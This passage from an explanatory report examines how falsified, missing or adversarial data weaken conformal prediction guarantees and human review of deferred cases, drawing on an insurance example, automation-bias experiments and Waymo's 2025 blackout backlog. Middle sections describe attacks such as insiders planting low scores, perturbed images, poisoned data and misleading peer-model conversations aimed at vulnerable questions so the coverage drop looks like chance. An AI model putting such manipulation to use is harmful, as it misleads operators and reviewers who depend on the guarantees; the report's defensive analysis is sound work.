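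Low false scores lower the cutoff and make sets smaller, so the tool decides more cases alone and appears to the operator to have improved. High false scores raise the cutoff and send more cases to people, which staff will notice. Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* that coverage stays at or above the target when the contaminating scores are generally higher, but this guarantee does not extend to low scores. On CIFAR-10N, a set of photographs with real labelling mistakes, ordinary conformal prediction had coverage well above the target. The paper's correction for label noise reduced the excess and gave smaller sets.

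An operator who knows what fraction of the data is corrupted can raise the coverage target to compensate. For random contamination, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) derived a corrected miss rate of α(1 − δ) in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, where α is the intended miss rate and δ is the corrupted fraction. When both are 10%, the corrected rate is 9%. In the example, the cutoff becomes the 91st smallest score and coverage returns to 81 ÷ 90, or 90%. Zhang and colleagues prove that no weaker correction works in every case.

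To withstand ten deliberately chosen changes, the insurer would have to raise the rank by ten, to 100. It has only 99 scores, so every prediction set would have to contain every possible answer. With 999 calibration claims, the rank would rise from 900 to 910, which is the same as aiming for 91% coverage. A larger calibration set therefore protects well against a fixed number of false records, as long as the insider cannot falsify more records as the set grows.

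### Weighting for a different mix of cases

When only the mix of inputs has changed, weighting the calibration cases can correct the cutoff, just as it can correct an estimated error rate. In the earlier example of 950 city claims and 50 village claims, suppose the prediction sets miss the true answer for 80 city claims and 20 village claims. Coverage is 90%, but it falls to 76% if half of the new claims come from villages.

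The insurer can give the two groups equal weight by counting each village claim as 10 claims and each city claim as 0.53, then raise the cutoff until the weighted share of misses is 10%. This restores coverage if the insurer knows the new mix, the change is purely a covariate shift, and the calibration data contain every kind of claim.

Barber and colleagues give a weighted version of conformal prediction for data that are not exchangeable, and they bound how much coverage can fall. The bound depends on how far the data are from exchangeable, which an operator usually cannot measure.

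### Prediction sets for incomplete records

Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) found in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* that standard methods had far too little coverage when the most important variable was missing. Their remedy is to hide the new case's missing fields in the calibration cases too. To decide a claim without a repair invoice, the insurer would remove the invoices from its calibration claims, score them again and find a new cutoff. This is valid if data are missing completely at random. It fails if customers leave out invoices that would harm their case, because the calibration claims would then include a larger share of honest claims than those submitted without an invoice.

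*Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to data missing for other reasons. The method fills in the missing values, hides fields to match the new case and reweights the calibration scores. The weights must be accurate, and the operator has to estimate them.

*Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) avoids filling in missing values. Its method learns a cutoff that depends on the recorded values and on which values are missing. It guarantees the target coverage, on average, among cases missing a particular measurement and among cases with each pattern of gaps that occurs in the calibration data. For other patterns, the guarantee is only approximate. The reason a value is missing does not matter, but the calibration cases and new cases must come from the same population, with the same recording practices.

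They tested the method on predicting how long patients would stay in intensive care, where a prediction set is a range of times. The records had 300 variables, and the test patients had 50 patterns of missing data. With a 90% target, coverage fell short by less than 0.5 percentage points on average across the patterns. A version that used filled-in values fell short by 4.9 points, with ranges of about the same length. Results were worst for patterns that rarely appeared in the calibration data.

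### Calibrating on attacked inputs

If an attacker alters new inputs, the operator can alter the calibration inputs in the same way before scoring them, which makes the two groups exchangeable again. Qian and Xing (November 2025) tested this in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, using the ten categories of CIFAR-10 and a 90% coverage target. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255.

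| Training of the classifier | Strength of attack on new images | Coverage | Average answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 steps, as in calibration | 89.3% | 8.0 of 10 |
| On attacked images (12 steps) | 8 steps, as in calibration | 90.0% | 1.1 of 10 |
| On attacked images (12 steps) | 2 steps | 70.7% | 1.2 of 10 |

Calibration on attacked images nearly restored coverage for the ordinary classifier, but the resulting sets listed eight of the ten categories, which makes them almost useless. Adversarial training made the sets small enough to act on. In the last row, however, the attack was weaker than the operator had prepared for, and coverage fell by 19 points. The paper's theory predicts higher coverage under a weaker attack, but the results matched that prediction for the ordinary classifier. Preparing a tool for the strongest expected attack may therefore cause it to lose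 coverage under milder ones.

Li reports a similar limit for software that looks for attacks in network traffic. Calibrating on altered traffic restored coverage when the alterations followed a known random process, but an attacker who could repeatedly query the model's score and adapt still reduced coverage by up to 19 percentage points. Weighting the calibration cases instead of altering them was not adequate.

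A stricter remedy is to use only information that the attacker cannot reach. Li removed every feature that an attacker could control, along with everything computed from those features. None of 180 attack attempts then changed the model's input, so the attacks could not affect coverage, but accuracy fell by 7 to 14 points. Leaving in the computed features reduced coverage by 0.5 to 1 point. An insurer could apply the same approach by ignoring the claimant's invoice and any total or average that depends on it.

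Attackers can also try to enlarge the prediction sets. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed small changes to images to make a classifier's sets as large as possible. The attacker doesn't need to know the operator's coverage target. If the tool defers cases with large sets to staff, this attack is another way to overload them. Training on such images made the sets smaller under this attack and others.

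### Poisoned training and calibration data

The coverage guarantee still holds when the training data are poisoned, provided that the calibration data are clean and exchangeable with new cases. Calibration takes place after training, so the cutoff adjusts to whatever the tool has learned. But the guarantee holds only on average across all claims, so the sets could still miss the right answer for every claim from the fraudulent garage.

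*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) presents a defence that protects individual prediction sets. To guard against poisoned training data, it trains classifiers on separate parts of the data, as in the voting certificates described earlier, and turns their votes into scores. To guard against poisoned calibration data, it divides the calibration cases into parts, builds a prediction set from each part and keeps only the answers that appear in enough of these sets.

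With 22 parts and a 90% target, an answer is kept only if it appears in at least 18 of the 22 sets. Each false calibration record can affect only one part, so four false records cannot remove an answer that appears in all 22 sets, but five could remove any answer. The defence depends on the operator knowing a limit on the number of false records and on training giving the same result each time.

Scholten and Günnemann tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 calibration images. The last column shows the share of sets from which the attacker provably cannot remove an answer:

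| False records | Average answers per set | Sets protected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in the calibration data | 0.94 | over 93% |
| 4 in the training data | 3.18 | over 34% |
| 3 in each | 3.41 | over 31% |

The prediction sets stayed small when protected against a few false calibration records. Protection against poisoned training data made them much larger, with more than three answers on average, because each of the 100 classifiers learns from only 1% of the images. The tool would therefore have to defer many images. As with the voting certificates, protection keeps a set stable, but the set may still leave out the correct answer.

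Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, enlarge the sets enough to guarantee that average coverage stays at the target when an attacker has altered the inputs of at most k calibration cases, each within a stated limit. The guarantee does not apply if the attacker adds or deletes records.

### Language models under misleading pressure

In a September 2026 study, Hu and Su calibrated language models on multiple-choice questions, with each model answering alone. They then showed the models the same kinds of questions with a made-up conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. In a typical message, "Mary" said she thought the answer was B. Nobody altered the training data, the calibration data or the questions themselves.

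Across four open models and two sets of questions, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the other models disagreed with one another or all gave the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%. With a separate cutoff for each model, coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B, although the two were almost equally confident when answering alone.

An attacker can hide the damage by choosing which questions to target. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities to make a combined system, and looked at the tenth of the questions where its confidence in the right answer was just high enough for its prediction sets to include that answer. Coverage on these questions fell from 87% to 47%. An attacker could also find good targets without knowing the right answers. When an attacker put pressure only on the 10% of questions with the lowest reported confidence, coverage on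 those fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, a drop that an operator might dismiss as chance.

The failure also affected the deferral rule. The combined system acted when its prediction set contained one answer and otherwise passed the question to a person. When pressure had changed its top answer from right to wrong, it acted on a wrong answer 12% of the time. The figure was 71% for Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested and the most confident before any pressure.

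Weighting cannot repair this. The questions are the same as before, so every calibration case gets the same weight, but the model now scores the answers differently. The operator could treat the conversation as part of the input, but the attacker can rewrite the conversation after seeing the operator's weights.

Recalibration on questions with the misleading conversations did restore coverage:

| Combined system | Coverage | Decided without a person |
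|---|---|---|
| No pressure, original cutoff | 90.1% | 44.6% |
| Pressure, original cutoff | 75.7% | 9.2% |
| Pressure, recalibrated cutoff | 90.0% | 3.6% |

Most of the fall in the last column came from the pressure, which made the system less certain on many questions. Recalibration accounts for the fall from 9.2% to 3.6%. It lowered the minimum probability for including an answer from 0.103 to 0.009, and the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four answers.

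### Is the restored guarantee worth having?

Recalibration cut the share of changed answers on which the system acted wrongly from 12.1% to 2.6% and brought coverage on the vulnerable tenth of questions back up to 84%. If a wrong action could kill someone and enough people are available, sending them nearly every case is better than keeping the original cutoff.

But 90% coverage is less useful than it sounds, because the sets contain an average of 3.1 of the four possible answers. Sets of that size picked at random would include the right answer about 78% of the time, so a person learns little from them. Any tool can reach 100% coverage by listing every answer, so coverage is informative only alongside the size of the sets.

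The guarantee also doesn't protect the few decisions the system still makes alone. At an acceptance rate of 44.6%, coverage of 90% limits the error rate among those decisions to about 22%. At 3.6%, it sets no limit, because the system would decide only 36 of 1,000 questions and could get all of them wrong while overall coverage was still as high as 96%. An operator who wants reliable automatic decisions has to measure their error rate directly, on cases that include the attack.

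People would also have more questions to handle, receiving 964 out of 1,000 under attack, compared with 554 when there was no pressure. The operator usually cannot tell which questions are under attack, so the looser cutoff must apply to all of them, and questions that are not under attack will also go to a person more often. If the operator could identify the attacked questions, it could remove the misleading messages instead of recalibrating.

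Where the task allows it, removing the messages from every question is the better solution. The model would then answer alone, as it did during calibration, so the original 90% coverage and 44.6% acceptance rate should both return. However, it would lose the help of other models when they are right. An insurer cannot remove a claimant's own account in this way, so it has to choose between making less accurate decisions from trusted records and sending many more claims to the adjusters.

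## How people act on confidence scores and deferred cases

Sending a doubtful case to a person improves the result only if the tool would have got it wrong and the person gets it right. The person may see only the case file, or may also see the tool's answer and confidence score. In experiments where people saw the answer and score, they often followed the tool even when other evidence in front of them contradicted it.

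### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Researchers use the term "automation bias" for following a tool's answer when it is wrong, and some use "conservatism bias" for rejecting an answer that is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both mistakes.

How often a person agrees with a tool is a poor measure of appropriate reliance. Suppose a tool is right on 80 of 100 claims. One adjuster accepts every answer and makes 20 errors. Another rejects 10 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, and also makes 20 errors. The second adjuster agrees with the tool on 80 claims, as often as it is right, but follows half of its wrong answers. If falsified claims then cut the tool's accuracy to 60% and both adjusters reject right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the first makes 40 errors and the second about 28. An operator who wants to know how a reviewer will cope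 with corrupted data has to count accepted wrong answers and rejected right answers separately.

### What a confidence score does to a reviewer

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when confidence scores are misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. After answering each one, participants saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for 10 of the 20 puzzles, whereas people in a pilot study had solved about 26% on their own. For eight puzzles, right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low confidence. For seven, these labels were reversed, and for the other five, the advice was labelled medium confidence.

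| | Label matched the advice | Label was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Appropriate reliance | 47% | 25% |

The automation bias figure compares how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept the right answer, and 1 would mean equally often. The conservatism bias figure compares how often people with a wrong answer rejected right advice with how often they accepted it. When the right advice came with low confidence, they mostly rejected it. The measure of appropriate reliance also counts cases where a person and the AI agree and the person's own confidence moves in the right direction.

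The matching labels, which Fregosi and colleagues call "calibrated", are closer to a perfect ranking, since a calibrated tool would sometimes be right at low confidence. Everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order, so the two columns come from different puzzles, and part of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty. The overall pattern still fits a simple habit of accepting confident advice and ignoring the rest, which works well with good scores but does harm when the scores are corrupted.

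Participants were also poor judges of the scores. On a four-point usefulness scale, they rated confident advice 2.48 and unconfident advice 1.87, but they rated matching labels (2.21) only slightly above reversed ones (2.09). An overconfident tool would therefore score better in a satisfaction survey.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared ways of telling people how reliable a tool is. They recruited 272 people online to judge from census records whether someone earned more than $80,000. After ten practice cases, each participant decided 40 more, on which the tool was right 80% of the time.

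| Information shown | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No tool | 78.0% |
| The tool's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, and a note that the tool is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer and its confidence score | 82.5% |
| The answer, the 80% figure and the tool's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the tool. Overall accuracy doesn't help much because it is the same for every case and can't show which answers to doubt. To find the accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a second model to group past cases by where the first model tended to fail.

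Behzad and colleagues chose the tool's eight errors so that half came with suitably low confidence and half with misleadingly high confidence. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who saw confidence scores had 39% lower odds of following a low-confidence error but 2.8 times the odds of following a high-confidence one. For people who saw the accuracy on similar cases, the odds were 45% lower for low-confidence errors and 1.9 times as high for high-confidence errors. Both kinds of information thus made people more likely to follow confident errors, the kind that falsified data tend to cause.

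When the AI in this experiment was wrong but confident, the information about similar cases did less harm than a confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant, and people who saw neither did better. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article for physicians that draws on the same experiment, describes the information as especially valuable in that situation, which these results don't support. The participants were also laypeople who learned the right answer after every decision, which few reviewers do.

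### Nurses and physicians

An Ohio State University study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 tested whether professional training protects against bad advice, using 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patients and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10 (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). Participants always saw vital signs and laboratory results. In some conditions they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, notes pointing to relevant data, or both.

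In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that the most accurate predictions made participants 53–67% better at separating emergencies from other patients, and the most misleading ones made them 96–120% worse. A fall of 100% means that participants' ratings no longer separated the two groups, and a larger fall means that they worried more about the patients who were safe. Without the AI, nurses easily handled some of the cases it got wrong. Adding the notes made little difference, even when they contradicted the prediction.

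The study is large and uses cases from real intensive-care records. But nearly all the participants were students, and the figures describe the best and worst predictions rather than the average effect of using the tool.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, July 2026) reports two experiments in which 223 physicians could have discovered an AI's error from their own results. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After deciding whether to give the drug, the physician saw whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered with or without it.

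| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Working drug: judged effectiveness, from 0 to 100 | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: judged effectiveness, from 0 to 100 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, the false labels led to results that seemed to confirm them. Physicians withheld the drug more often from "less sensitive" patients, so about 48% of those patients would have recovered, compared with 65% of the others. Physicians could have avoided being misled by comparing only the patients they had treated. Their judgment in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because they still considered the drug moderately effective for "less sensitive" patients even though they had left most of them untreated and about 70% of them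 recovered anyway.

These results may not hold in a hospital. The participants identified themselves as physicians on a recruitment website, and they had no relevant medical knowledge because the disease was invented. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the label may have been a reasonable response to that uncertainty. The study also had no comparison group without an AI. Their earlier study of the general public found the same pattern without describing the labels as AI-based, so people may trust any official classification in this way.

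Evidence is mixed on whether experience helps people resist or recover from a tool's mistakes. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) cites a study of wound assessment in which more experienced clinicians were less susceptible to wrong advice. The Ohio State researchers say neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

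### Why a second opinion is worth less on corrupted data

A person who receives a deferred case usually sees the same record the tool had. If a claimant forged the repair invoice, the adjuster sees the forged invoice too, and it can lead the adjuster and the tool to make the same error.

Suppose a tool and an adjuster each decide the same 1,000 claims and each get 100 wrong, and the insurer investigates only the claims on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, the adjuster also gets 10% of the tool's 100 wrong claims wrong, so ten shared errors go uninvestigated. Now suppose that forged invoices cause 50 of the tool's errors and that 40 of these also fool the adjuster. If the adjuster's other 60 errors are spread evenly over the remaining 950 claims, about three of them coincide with the tool's other errors, and about 43 shared errors go uninvestigated.

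| | Independent errors | Shared forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the tool and of the adjuster | 90% each | 90% each |
| Errors that escape | 10 | 43 |
| Claims on which they agree | 820 | 886 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 4.9% |

The number of undetected errors more than quadruples even though neither the tool nor the adjuster has become less accurate. They also agree more often, which the insurer could easily take as a sign that the system is working well.

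Reviewers may also take false comfort from a model's agreement with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked people to predict whether participants in speed dating would want to meet again. When people had no information about a model's accuracy, they relied on it more if it had agreed with them on cases where they felt sure. Lu and Yin warn that people may therefore rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could correct them. When people were shown a model's overall accuracy, they largely relied on that instead. However, an accuracy figure from clean data would be misleading once the data were corrupted.

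Showing people the tool's answer can lead them to repeat its errors, even when the record is uncorrupted. In an experiment from *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified tissue samples with or without recommendations from a biased AI. On ten of the samples, those who saw the recommendations averaged 2.21 errors, compared with 0.69 for those who did not.

Deferral also gives people the hardest cases. An insurer that used its adjusters' 8% error rate on all claims would expect 16 errors on the 200 deferred claims, but the adjusters actually make 30.

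The confidence score gives the adjuster little help with these claims, because a score of 60% doesn't show whether a photograph is blurred, a document is missing or two dates conflict.

### When many cases arrive at once

An operator who plans staffing from an average day may assume that deferrals are independent. If each of the insurer's 1,000 daily claims independently had a 20% chance of deferral, the expected number would be 200, with a standard deviation of about 13. Staff who can review 250 claims a day would then be overloaded less than once in 10,000 days.

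Corruption breaks this assumption because one fault can lower the tool's confidence on many claims at once. Suppose the system that receives invoices fails for a day and the tool defers 800 claims. Staff review 250 that day, leaving 550. On each later day they can review only 50 more claims than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another 11 working days.

Something similar happened to Waymo's driverless cars on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and some of the resulting delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo eventually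 paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park.

Nobody had falsified anything, but the case shows how one missing signal can overload human reviewers. Waymo had adopted the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told a later city hearing that the cars had coped well early on and that the difficulties grew as the blackout continued into the evening.

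Waymo's account omits the number of requests and the length of the delays. The surge also slowed the company's hotline for emergency services, according to a summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. City dispatchers called that line 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software.

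Waymo responded by reducing the number of requests. Its director explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can now alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, so cars need not request help at each dark traffic light. One human decision then replaces thousands, but a mistake in it would affect every car, so it deserves more careful checking than any single request.

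### Designing the handover

Independent data are the most direct remedy for shared errors. In the example with 50 forged invoices, suppose the adjuster phones each garage on a number from a public register, and only five forgeries still succeed. The number of undetected errors then falls from 43 to about eight. But at ten minutes a call, checking 200 deferred claims would take 33 hours a day, so the insurer might call only about expensive claims and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because it can include claims that the tool accepted with confidence.

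Hiding the tool's answer until the adjuster has made a decision is cheaper. It keeps the answer from influencing that decision, but a forged document can still mislead both the adjuster and the tool. The insurer must also make the decision final, or at least record it, because participants in the puzzle experiment answered first too, and some still gave up right answers after seeing confident wrong advice.

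Stating why a case was deferred could direct the adjuster's attention. "The invoice date is earlier than the accident" is more useful than a score of 60%. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments attached reasons to deferred cases. In the Ohio State study, notes about relevant data had little effect when shown beside a prominent prediction. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested descriptions of where an AI tended to fail, and the benefit varied by task. On one task, accuracy rose mainly because people relied on the AI more in the cases without a warning. A reason for deferral may similarly lead an adjuster to check the date and overlook everything else. The reason should therefore name a specific conflict or gap without suggesting an answer.

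Test cases with known answers show whether the other remedies work, though they don't correct errors directly. If the insurer planted 50 harmless forgeries and the adjusters detected 35, their detection rate would be 70%, give or take about 13 percentage points. The test should include claims that the tool gets confidently wrong, because a reviewer who does well when the tool is right may do badly when it is wrong. The Ohio State researchers likewise recommend testing people and tools together with good, mediocre and poor predictions before anyone relies on them.

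Such tests may also keep reviewers alert. Harvard's D3 Institute describes an experiment in which recruiters with an obviously imperfect AI spent longer on each application and checked the AI's claims, while those with a better AI worked faster and delegated more. A tool with an excellent record on clean data may therefore have the least watchful reviewers when the data is corrupted. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* suggests occasionally taking the AI away to keep people's skills sharp. But planted cases can cover only the kinds of forgery the insurer has thought of, so it would need to keep adding new ones.

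Finally, the operator needs a safe default for when nobody is free to handle a deferred case. Stopping is sensible for one car, but many stopped cars can block traffic across a city. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law and policy, noted that some of Waymo's cars were blocking others, and that this is hard to resolve if the operator treats each car as independent. The default therefore has to be safe when it applies to hundreds of cases at once.

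By default, the insurer might hold each deferred claim, tell the customer about the delay and pay up to €200 at once for urgent needs such as a hire car. If an attacker forced 100 deferrals in a day, the insurer would lose at most €20,000 in advance payments, and honest customers with urgent needs would still get some money at once. The insurer could review the largest claims first and group those with the same fault, but it should not lower the confidence threshold to clear the queue.
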